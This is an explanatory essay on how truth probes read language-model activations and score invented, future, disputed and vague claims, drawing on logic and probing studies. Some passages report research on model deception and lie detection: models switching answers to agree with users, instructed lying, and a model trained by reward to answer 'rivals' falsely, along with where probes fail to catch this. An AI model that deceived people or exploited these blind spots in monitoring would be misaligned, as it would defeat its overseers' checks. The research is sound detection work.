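# How truth probes score claims that are unverifiable, disputed or unknown to the model

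## Truth probes and the claims they are trained on

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activity while the model processes a statement, and outputs a number meant to indicate whether the statement is true. Researchers use truth probes to study how language models represent facts, and hope to use them to catch cases where a model outputs something it internally represents as false. They have trained nearly every probe in the literature on settled facts, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Much of what people ask language models about is less settled.

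A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", along with false versions that name the wrong country, will also return a score for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", although neither place exists. That sentence comes from a dataset in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), which includes invented places so that a model could have no knowledge of them. The probe can score it because every sentence yields a list of numbers from which the probe calculates a score, and the training data contained only two labels, true and false.

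### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A ten-token sentence therefore produces about 1.3 million numbers. A typical probe uses only one vector.

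That vector is conventionally taken from the last token, often the full stop. These models read from left to right, so only the vector at the last position can draw on the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, supported this convention with an experiment. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, an earlier Meta model, two city statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled false one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied activations from that run into the first, one position and layer at a time. If a copied vector pushed the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE, it carried something the answer depended on. One cluster of these influential vectors was at the statement's last word and closing punctuation. The largest model they tested, with 70 billion parameters,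 showed this pattern for cities but not for Spanish translations.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad distrust the convention. When they applied last-token probes at earlier positions, they got confident scores on words like "the" and "city", before the sentence had asserted anything. Evidently a probe can give a confident score when there is no claim to assess, so a confident score doesn't show that a claim is settled.

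The choice of layer also matters. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) picks the layer where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is layer 12, counting from zero. Poulis and colleagues ran the same calculation over a wider range of tasks and found that this separation peaks at different layers for different tasks.

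Given the chosen vector *h*, a linear probe computes

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *w* is a list of weights learned in training, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Some researchers centre the activations first and drop *b*. Geometrically, *w* is an arrow in the space of activations. It is called a truth direction because true statements lie further along it than false ones. The score is the statement's signed distance from the boundary between the two classes, multiplied by the length of *w*.

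Researchers commonly pass this number through a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88 and a score of 4 becomes about 0.98. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that this mapping does not make the score a calibrated probability. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that 70% of the statements scored 0.7 are true.

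The simplest way to find *w* is the difference-of-means probe, which subtracts the average vector of the false statements from the average vector of the true ones and needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark call their version mass-mean probing. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, they add a correction that tilts the boundary to account for other features that vary in the data.

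Logistic regression instead searches for the weights whose sigmoid outputs best match the labels, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. That makes it a good classifier, but the direction it finds can point away from the feature of interest. If another property of the sentences overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression turns *w* to reduce the interference. Marks and Tegmark compared the two probes by adding each one's direction to the activations of false statements, to see whether the model would start labelling them TRUE. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled them TRUE as confidently as it does true statements, the difference-of-means direction from the city data reached 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. In the 70-billion-parameter model the two were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

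A third kind of probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), is trained without labels. It uses pairs of statements with opposite truth values to search for a direction that separates the members of each pair.

### Why the training statements are so simple

Marks and Tegmark built their city dataset from a list of world cities. They kept cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, dropped city-states and cities that shared a name, and wrote one true and one false sentence for each remaining city. They drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true sentences, so that a sentence ending in "China" was not disproportionately likely to be true. For the Spanish vocabulary set, Marks went through the entries by hand and deleted words with more than one viable translation.

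It makes sense to train truth probes on statements that the model almost certainly "knows", because a failure is then unlikely to mean that the model lacks the fact. If a probe fails on hard or unclear statements, nobody can tell whether the model lacks a representation of truth or just lacks the fact.

The datasets also leave out statements that are neither true nor false. In CommonClaim, one of the test sets Marks and Tegmark borrowed, human labellers marked each statement true, false or neither, and the dataset recorded where they disagreed. Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements marked true or false without disagreement. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the statements that would have shown how the probe scores a claim with no agreed verdict.

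They acknowledge a drawback of restricting the data to simple, uncontroversial statements. For such statements, "true" coincides with "widely believed" and with "believed by educated people", so no probe trained on them can tell these properties apart. They could test one rival explanation, that the probe merely detects likely text. For plain city sentences, truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence. For negated ones, the correlation is −0.63, because the model assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and likelihood were negatively correlated, while the truth probes of the larger models mostly remained accurate.

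*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether published probes rely only on wording by comparing them with a classifier that is given only the words of a statement and no activations. The words-only classifier, trained on city sentences and their negations, is right half the time on negated Spanish translations, which is chance. The published difference-of-means probes reach 0.96 and 0.99, so they pick up something beyond phrasing, at least for simple statements.

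Truth probes are still trained on this material. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model's behaviour, fits its truth probe to four sets of 354 statements, covering cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both. It then uses the probe to score claims about the contrasting worlds in its experiment, which have nothing to do with geography or vocabulary. Whether those scores can be trusted depends on how far a truth direction generalises.

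### How far truth directions generalise

The usual measure of a truth probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 is perfect ordering, and anything well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score false statements higher than true ones.

Early probes did poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a logistic-regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It classified 82% of held-out TruthfulQA items correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks to about 70%, and the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

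Part of the weakness lies in the models rather than the probes. Bao and colleagues first checked that a probe can't produce a truth direction by itself. On a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.58, against 1.0 on the trained model. They then trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes trained on simple statements also carried over to question answering. Using one to filter a model's answers to trivia questions left 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, so 36% of the remaining answers were still wrong.

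In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the others, but their AUROC dropped to about 0.55 on two kinds of lying: a model switching its answer to agree with the user, and statements that follow an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all of these types, including both kinds of lying, did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and narrow truth directions coexist, and that a probe's failure to transfer does not prove that there is no general direction.

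They are right about the inference. But results from joint training support conclusions only about the kinds of statement included in it, and they warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new forms of deception. The same caution should apply to new kinds of claim. Their data is also narrower than the labels suggest. The ethical items describe behaviour that people generally recognise as right or wrong, and the fictional items are facts fixed by a story, so each statement still has an agreed answer.

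Truth probes can fail to generalize even among plain factual statements. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on city sentences at an early layer almost always ranks false negated city sentences above true ones. This error disappears by the middle layers, but errors on counting statements are more persistent. For statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained directly on the longer lists scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement can make the best-fitting direction almost perpendicular to the original one.

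Probe performance also depends on how a statement is written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, scrambled word order and translation into French and Spanish. They retrained the probe on each altered version, so a drop in performance points to a change in the activations rather than an outdated probe. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.96 or better on simple true/false statements before the changes, and separation shrank as the text became more surprising to the model. The largest Llama model degraded fastest. This seems at odds with the better transfer that Bao and colleagues saw in more capable models, but Bao and colleagues tested whether a direction still works on a different type of sentence, while Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements stay separable in odd-looking text. Negation,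 the change Bao and colleagues studied, did not reduce the performance of Haller and colleagues' retrained probes.

### Claims outside both classes

In all of these experiments, probes separate true statements from false ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe could get a perfect 1.0 while giving every true statement 0.99 and every false one 0.90. The results so far don't determine how a probe will score a statement that belongs to neither class.

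The probe might score the Staakess claim near 0.5. This could mean that the model has no support for the claim or for its denial or, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, that the probe doesn't separate true claims from false ones in that region of activation space. Without calibration, the two cases look identical.

Scores might instead track plausibility. For example, a sentence that places an invented city with a Baltic-sounding name in Latvia might score higher than one that places it in Peru. That would suggest that the truth direction partly reflects how well a statement fits familiar patterns. This would be hard to detect with real cities, because true sentences about them also tend to sound plausible.

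The probe might instead return an extreme score, such as 0.97 or 0.02. Its boundary was fitted to settled facts, so it would be scoring a kind of claim absent from its training data, and a high score alone would not be evidence that the model has any information about the claim. A firm "false" is defensible for the claim about Staakess, a supposed city in Marbate, because no such city exists. It would be much harder to defend for a claim about next year's election result or a moral question on which informed people disagree.

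## Kinds of claim that have no available verdict

A claim about next year's election can't be verified until the election happens, while a claim about an invented city such as Staakess can never be verified because the city doesn't exist. A single third label alongside "true" and "false" hides this difference. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, for example, describe one "neither" category that covers statements about things absent from the training data, contested claims and underspecified propositions, but they use only invented entities to represent it.

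The table below divides the category into nine kinds of claim. The third column shows whether the answer is unknown to the model, unknown to humanity, or not yet settled by any fact. The last column gives the label that a fair annotator with good reference works would choose.

| Kind of claim | Example | Who lacks the answer | Fair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled but unknown to this model | "The city of Bissau is in Congo", for a model that never met the name | The model | False |
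| Settled after the training cutoff | "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election", for a model with a 2023 cutoff | The model | True |
| Not yet settled | "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" | Humanity and the model; on some views, the world too | Open, until the outcome is known |
| Unknown to anyone | "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" | Humanity and the model | Unknown |
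| Disputed | "Capital punishment is unjust" | Humanity lacks agreement; philosophers dispute whether the world lacks an answer | Disputed |
| About something that does not exist | "The city of Staakess is located in France" | At most the model | False, or neither on some views |
| True only in a fiction | "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" | Nobody, once the annotator knows whether the claim is about the stories | True in the stories, not of real London |
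| Too vague or incomplete to judge | "The city is large" | The world, because the sentence leaves open what would make it true | Neither |
| Not a claim | "Is Riga in Latvia?" | Nobody, because the sentence asserts nothing | Not applicable |

### Missing knowledge and missing facts

The claim that Bissau is in Congo is easy to check on a map and false, because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use this claim to point out that a model may never have come across the name, in which case the claim is false but outside what the model knows. The result of an election held after the training cutoff is also settled but unknown to the model. More text from before the cutoff could teach the model where Bissau is but not who won the election.

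For both claims, the annotator has to choose whether the label describes the world or the model's knowledge. Testing whether a probe tracks the truth requires the label "false" for the Bissau sentence, but testing whether it reads the model's knowledge may require "neither". Researchers often can't be sure which label the second test needs, because outsiders seldom know exactly what is in the training data. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise earlier probing work for treating labels about the world as labels about the model.

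Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have neither proved it nor found an exception, although on the usual understanding of mathematics it is already either true or false. The evidence favors the conjecture even though the answer is unknown. Computers have checked it for an enormous range of numbers, and a mathematician could reasonably be very confident in it while refusing to label it true. A probe score of 0.9 would be hard to fault, even though no annotator could mark that score correct.

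Claims are disputed for different reasons. The disagreement over whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is partly about the evidence, and better studies might narrow it. People who disagree about whether capital punishment is unjust may accept all the same evidence. Whether "A hot dog is a sandwich" is true depends on what "sandwich" means, so an agreed definition would end the argument. "Disputed" fits all three claims, but the label is much more useful if the annotator also records what the disagreement is about.

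The label for the claim about Sherlock Holmes depends on whether the annotator reads it as a claim about the stories. Ying and colleagues judge fictional statements by the story, so they would label it true. An annotator who reads it as a claim about a resident of Victorian London would label it false, or neither true nor false. If researchers train a probe under one convention and test it under the other, the probe will appear to fail even if it has learned the training convention perfectly.

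"The city is large" can't be judged true or false until the speaker says which city and how large. More information about the world wouldn't supply those details. Questions and sentence fragments can't be judged either, because they assert nothing. A fragment such as "The city of Riga is in" could be completed to make a true sentence or a false one.

Even a precise claim can have no consistent label if it refers to its own probe score. Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* gives the example "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE", which is true if the probe outputs FALSE and false if it outputs TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way. A score of 0.5 is consistent for the simpler "This sentence is not true", but not for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5".

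### Statements about the future

An unsettled prediction may lack a truth value, or it may have one that nobody knows yet. Aristotle raised this problem in *On Interpretation* with the example of a sea battle tomorrow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* credits him with the view that statements about events that may or may not happen cannot be true or false, though scholars have long disagreed about what he meant.

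This view responds to an argument that the future is inevitable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* gives a medieval version. Suppose there will be a sea battle tomorrow. Then it was already true yesterday that a battle would take place in two days. Nobody can change what was true yesterday, so nobody can now prevent the battle. If there will be no battle, the same reasoning makes peace inevitable. Either there will be a battle or there won't, so whatever happens tomorrow is inevitable.

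The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz resisted this conclusion in the 1920s and 1930s by denying that either prediction is true or false today. He gave such statements a third value, "undetermined", which logicians often write as ½. In his system, the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and "A or B" takes the higher of the two values. "There will be a sea battle tomorrow" and its negation therefore both have the value ½.

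"There will or will not be a sea battle tomorrow" also gets the value ½, although it seems plainly true. Arthur Prior, the logician who founded modern tense logic, objected that Aristotle accepted this statement as true. Prior also argued that changing the rules wouldn't help. "Battle or no battle" and "battle or battle" both combine ½ with ½, so any system that calculates the value of a statement only from the values of its parts must give both the same value, even though only "battle or no battle" is certain.

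Probabilities don't have this problem. If a battle has a 50% chance, "battle or no battle" has a probability of 1 and "battle or battle" has a probability of 0.5. A middling probe score on a prediction could in principle correspond to Łukasiewicz's third value or to an even chance. One way to tell them apart would be to look at the probe's score on a statement that joins the prediction and its negation with "or".

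Prior himself preferred to count all such predictions as false. On this view, "There will be a sea battle" is true only if a battle takes place in every possible future. Logicians call the view Peircean, after the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Prior believed in free choice and thought nothing could make a statement about a free decision true before the person decided. Todd (2021) also argues in *The Open Future* that future contingents, meaning statements about events that are neither impossible nor inevitable, are all false.

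The Peircean view has awkward results. If tomorrow's weather is open, "It will be sunny in London tomorrow" and "It will not be sunny in London tomorrow" are both false, while "It is not the case that it will be sunny in London tomorrow" is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, everyday English hardly distinguishes between the two negative sentences. Also, even if the sun does shine, the prediction that it would was still false when it was made.

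In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham held that predictions are already true or false. Tomorrow's events determine whether a prediction made today is true, so nobody can check it today, and its truth doesn't force the events to happen. On this view, yesterday's truths about tomorrow are not fixed in the way that yesterday's weather is, so the argument for inevitability fails when it treats them as fixed. Critics such as Richmond Thomason and John MacFarlane object that if several futures are really possible, nothing can single one out as the actual future. Defenders can appeal to ordinary speech, where someone who says it will be sunny tomorrow means more than that it might be and less than that it must be.

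These positions imply different labels for a dataset of predictions. A researcher who waits for the outcomes and then marks each prediction true or false is following Ockham. On Łukasiewicz's view, those labels are wrong for the day each prediction was made. On the Peircean view, the researcher should have marked every prediction about an open matter false, including the ones that came true.

Ockham's position is the most practical for testing probes because it lets researchers check predictions against outcomes, provided they record the date of each prediction. It also allows "The sun will rise tomorrow" to be true. Most people would call that sentence true, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't a necessary truth. A strict third-value rule would give it the same label as a prediction about a coin toss.

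### Claims about things that do not exist

The verdict on a claim about Staakess depends on whether a sentence about something that doesn't exist is false or has no truth value, which waiting for an outcome won't settle. The standard positions on this question come from Bertrand Russell and P. F. Strawson.

In *On Denoting*, Russell (1905) argued that a phrase such as "the present King of France" has no meaning by itself and only contributes to the meaning of a whole sentence. On his analysis, "The city of Staakess is located in France" claims that exactly one city called Staakess exists and that it is located in France. No such city exists, so the claim is false. Russell called "The King of France is bald" "plainly false" for the same reason.

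The negated sentence, "The city of Staakess is not located in France", is harder. Normally either a statement or its negation must be true, yet Staakess would be missing both from a list of the cities in France and from a list of the cities elsewhere. Russell raised this puzzle about the King of France, who is on neither the list of bald things nor the list of things that aren't bald. His solution was that the "not" can apply to different parts of the claim, which gives the Staakess sentence two readings:

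- Exactly one city called Staakess exists, and it is not located in France. This is false, because the city doesn't exist.
- It is not the case that exactly one city called Staakess exists and is located in France. This is true, again because the city doesn't exist.

Only the true reading of the negated sentence is the negation of the original claim, so an annotator who follows Russell can mark the affirmative sentence false and the negated one true without contradiction.

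Strawson rejected this analysis in 1950. In his view, a speaker who uses the phrase "the city of Staakess" presupposes, or takes for granted, that the city exists, rather than asserting it. According to the summary *Strawson on Referring*, if the speaker fails to refer to anything, the question of truth or falsity doesn't arise. The negated sentence presupposes the same city, so an annotator who follows Strawson would label both sentences "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also label both affirmative and negated statements about invented cities "neither", but their reason is that a model can't have learned about the cities.

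People's intuitions don't consistently favour either philosopher. PhilPapers' *Presuppositional Account of Descriptions* notes that many find Strawson's view plausible for "The King of France is bald" but much less plausible for "The King of France is sitting in that chair". This is probably because anyone can look at the chair and see that no king is in it. Similarly, anyone can check a list of French cities and find no Staakess. But the dataset's sentence places Staakess in Marbate, which is also invented, so there is no list to check. Someone who shares these intuitions might call a claim that places Staakess in France false, and the dataset's claim neither true nor false.

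The same collection also uses invented words, but in claims about the words themselves. On a natural reading, "Kharter is not a synonym of a greging" is true, because neither word means anything in English and so they don't share a meaning, but the dataset labels it neither true nor false.

Russell later dismissed the disagreement about the word "false" as "purely a verbal question", and Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, sets out to argue that he was right. That answer may be enough for philosophy, but a probe is trained to predict labels, so moving thousands of sentences from "false" to "neither" changes the resulting classifier.

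### Defining "neither" by the model's support

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad don't have to choose between Russell and Strawson, because they define all three labels relative to the model. They write *K* for the knowledge that a model acquires in training and P(φ | *K*) for the support that this knowledge gives to a statement φ. They then set two thresholds, ζ and ξ, each above 0 and no higher than 1:

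- φ is true if P(φ | *K*) ≥ ζ.
- φ is false if P(not-φ | *K*) ≥ ξ.
- φ is neither if P(φ | *K*) < ζ and P(not-φ | *K*) < ξ.

These labels describe the model's grounds for a verdict. A popular misconception can count as "true" if the training data support it strongly enough, and the claim about Bissau can count as "neither" even though it can be checked on a map. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe the truth of a "neither" statement as "currently undefined", but by their definition the label shows only that the model lacks enough support for a verdict. It doesn't show that the statement is neither true nor false, as Strawson and Łukasiewicz thought some statements are.

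Under the definition, a claim can also have a verdict where Łukasiewicz would give none. Suppose both thresholds are 0.8 and a model assesses "This fair die will not land on six" before the roll. The probability is 5/6, or about 0.83, so the statement counts as true.

If "support" means ordinary probability, the values for a statement and its negation add up to 1. With both thresholds at 0.8, a statement is "neither" only if its probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A claim about a city's location can fall outside that range even when the model knows nothing about the city. Suppose a model assumes that the city of Staakess exists but knows nothing else about it. Only a small share of the world's cities are in France, so the model might reasonably assign a probability of 0.03 to Staakess being there. The negation then gets 0.97, and the claim counts as false.

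Ignorance can produce "neither" only if support for a claim and support for its negation can both be low. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad allow for this by rejecting the assumption that the two values always add up to 1. They attribute that assumption to probes that place truth and falsehood at opposite ends of a single axis. Support in their sense would have to be more like an amount of evidence than a probability. This is coherent, but the probability notation obscures it.

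Even on this reading, "neither" may be the wrong verdict on a claim about an invented city. If a model knows nearly every large city in France, the fact that it has never encountered Staakess is evidence that no large French city has that name. This supports "The city of Staakess is not located in France", perhaps strongly enough to reach the threshold. The correct verdict on the affirmative claim would then be "false" under Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, as it is under Russell's analysis.

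Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to check whether synthetic statements capture how models represent unknown, ambiguous or context-dependent facts. They suggest using events from after the training period or texts that reflect human uncertainty.

Their city dataset contains 876 affirmative and 876 negated statements about invented places, all labeled "neither". If a probe scored every affirmative statement as false and every negated one as true, it would match Russell's analysis on all 1,752 statements, but every answer would be wrong according to the dataset's labels.

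## What a truth probe might be measuring, and the scores each possibility predicts

Whether a confident "false" for the claim about Staakess is a mistake depends on what the probe measures. It might measure truth, but several other quantities are also high for true statements about real cities and low for false ones, so a probe could follow any of them and still pass the usual tests. These quantities take different values on claims that are unverifiable, disputed or unknown to the model.

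### The candidates

A probe's score for a statement such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" could follow any of these quantities:

- Truth in the world: 1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false, and no value if it is neither.
- The model's credence: the model's degree of belief in the statement, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Whether language models have credences at all is an open question.
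- Plausibility: how likely the sentence is as text, or how well it fits familiar patterns, whether or not it is true.
- Majority assertion: the share of texts asserting the statement, among all the training texts that take a side on it. It has no value if no text takes a side.
- Recognition: how strongly the model associates the things that the statement links, because they often appeared together in training. Marks and Tegmark call this "close association" and give Beijing and China as an example.
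- A by-product of the training set: any feature that goes with the label "true" only because of how researchers chose or worded the statements.

A truth probe's only input is the activations the model computes from the sentence and from what it learned in training. The probe therefore can't directly detect whether a claim is true in the world. A claim about who won an election held after the training cutoff would get the same score whoever won.

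A probe that outputs probabilities doesn't necessarily measure the model's credences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a post by two philosophers about measuring the beliefs of language models, points out that training penalises the probe, not the model, for the probabilities the probe outputs. The probe learns to convert whatever information it uses from the activations into numbers that minimise its own errors on the training labels.

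By-products can be hard to spot. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier work rebuilding a probe design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose datasets of simple facts contained no negated sentences. When they added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. A similar by-product helps explain the early-layer errors that Poulis and colleagues found on negated city sentences. At layer 7, a direction that flips for negated sentences accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a direction that works for both affirmative and negated sentences accounts for about 10%.

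### Why accuracy on settled facts cannot separate them

All the quantities are normally high for "The city of Riga is in Latvia" and low for "The city of Riga is in Peru". Negation can help rule some of them out. "The city of Riga is not in Latvia" is false but links two closely associated names, so a probe that measured recognition would score it too high. Truth, credence and majority assertion are all low for that sentence, so negation doesn't distinguish between them.

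Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this problem is inherent in the method, because statements that researchers can label with certainty also tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and accepted by scientists. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists eleven properties that would have given a probe impressive results on the datasets it examined. One is "true or ambiguous". A probe that tracked this property would classify settled facts perfectly but also give a high score to "France is hexagonal", one of the post's examples of a debatable statement.

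Some experiments deliberately exclude the cases that could show whether a probe tracks truth or the model's belief. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the answer it gives consistently, over five samples, when it acts as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The study discards every question on which this answer is wrong, which suits its purpose of testing whether probes can recover something the model demonstrably knows. On the remaining questions, labeling answers by truth or by default belief gives the same labels.

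Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls complete agreement of this kind perfect aliasing and shows what follows from it. Fitting a linear probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise a total error,

total error = Σ loss(*w* · *hᵢ* + *b*, *yᵢ*)

where *hᵢ* is the activation vector of statement *i* and *yᵢ* is its label. Suppose a second label, *zᵢ*, equals *yᵢ* for every statement. Replacing *y* with *z* leaves the total error unchanged for every choice of *w* and *b*, so both labels produce the same probe. Adding a million more statements makes no difference if the labels agree on those too.

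Jayabahu demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. On ally trials the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on those trials are the same probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels must add up to 1.

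In one experiment, Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the 0.006 alone does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the bit, it may have read a retained copy of the prompt.

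When two labels match on every training example, the match doesn't determine which one a probe will follow on new data. Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under one system prompt and the other carried over from a different prompt. Both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.080 for truth and the other 0.986.

Telling the candidates apart requires cases where they predict different scores. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for cases where the truth differed from the model's own judgement. Four models with at most 14 billion parameters answered questions about maths and film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong answers and asked the models whether their answers were correct. Sometimes a model rejected its own correct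 answer or endorsed a wrong one. In Lu's illustration, a model gives 197 for 14 × 14, then assigns a probability of 0.86 to being right.

A probe that tracked truth should rank correct answers the model rejected above wrong answers it endorsed. Lu trained difference-of-means probes on correctness labels in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed order. This fits a probe that measures the model's credence better than one that measures truth. However, Lu included only confident judgements, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. A model's "yes" may also express commitment to its answer rather than an assessment of it.

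Lu and Jayabahu could separate their candidates because they knew the correct answers. Researchers also know the answers for popular misconceptions and can later learn them for events after the training cutoff. They don't have answers for open conjectures or disputed moral claims, so they can only compare the pattern of scores with the pattern each candidate predicts.

### Predictions for four claims

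The table gives these predictions for four claims from the previous section: "The city of Staakess is located in France", "Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election" (for a model with a 2023 cutoff), Goldbach's conjecture, and "Capital punishment is unjust". "High" means a score near 1 and "low" means a score near 0.

| Candidate | Invented city | Event after the cutoff | Open conjecture | Disputed moral claim |
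|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | Low, or no value if the claim is neither true nor false | High | High or low, but nobody knows which | High or low if there is a moral fact, otherwise no value |
| The model's credence | Low, about 0.005 or less | Middling | High | Middling if training supports both sides about equally |
| Plausibility | Higher if "Staakess" sounds French | High, and high for other leading candidates too | High | High, and high for the negation too |
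| Majority assertion | No value, because no text mentions the city | Depends on the forecasts made before the cutoff | Unclear, because most texts call it unproved | Matches the larger side in the training text |
| Recognition | Low, and low for the negation too | Fairly high, because Trump and US elections are a familiar pairing | High, because the statement is famous | High, and high for the negation too |
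| By-product of the training set | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

A single score is rarely enough to choose between these rows. A score of 0.9 for Goldbach's conjecture fits credence, plausibility and recognition, and it fits truth if the conjecture is true. Pairs of scores are more useful. A credence of 0.9 in a statement requires a credence of 0.1 in its negation, but both sentences can be plausible or familiar. High scores for both "Capital punishment is unjust" and "Capital punishment is not unjust" would therefore count against credence. High scores for several candidates' victories in the same election would suggest that the probe measures plausibility.

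"No value" in the table means that the possibility predicts no particular score, rather than a score of 0.5. A probe that tracked what most people assert about settled facts would still return some score for Staakess.

Some evidence suggests that truth and popular belief have different directions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that its truth probe is nearly perpendicular to a probe separating "era-believed" claims, which are plausible-sounding falsehoods, from "era-false" ones. This makes it less likely that the truth probe just measures what people of some period accepted, although the paper notes that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that their probes may not measure truth.

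### Confident scores from ignorance

A model that knows nothing about a city's location can still have confident credences about it, even though a score of 0.5 might seem natural. Suppose a model takes Staakess to be a real city and treats about 195 countries as equally likely locations. Its credence should be 1/195, or roughly 0.5%, in "Staakess is in France" and 194/195, or roughly 99.5%, in "Staakess is not in France".

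A credence of 0.5 would be hard to defend here. The same ignorance applies to Spain, Peru and every other country, and 195 credences of 0.5 add up to 97.5 when they should add up to 1. The exact figure depends on how the model divides up the possibilities. Weighting countries by their number of cities would give France more than the 0.5% it gets from an equal split, as with the previous section's figure of 3%, but any reasonable method gives a low number.

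Doubt about whether Staakess exists further lowers the model's credence in "Staakess is in France" and makes its credence in the negated sentence depend on how that sentence is read. Suppose the model's credence that the city exists is 10%, and its credence that the city is in France falls to 0.05%. On Russell's broad reading, the negated sentence is true if there is no such city, so the credence is 99.95%. The narrow reading requires the city to exist somewhere else, so the credence is just under 10%. A probe that gave the negated sentence a low score could therefore still be measuring a coherent credence.

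The sentence itself might also count as evidence. Suppose the model treats "Staakess is in France" as written by someone who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are spread evenly over the other countries. Before reading the sentence, the model should give France a probability of 0.5%. But a mistaken writer could name any of 194 wrong countries and would rarely pick France, so the sentence is strong evidence for France. That evidence offsets the low starting probability, and the credence after reading the sentence is 90%.

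On similar assumptions, "Staakess is not in France", read separately, also gets 90%. The two scores can coherently add up to 180% because each credence is based on different evidence. If the writer is right half the time, as in a balanced probing dataset, both sentences get 50%. The table's prediction of 0.005 or less therefore assumes that the model doesn't treat the statement as testimony.

### How much evidence a credence rests on

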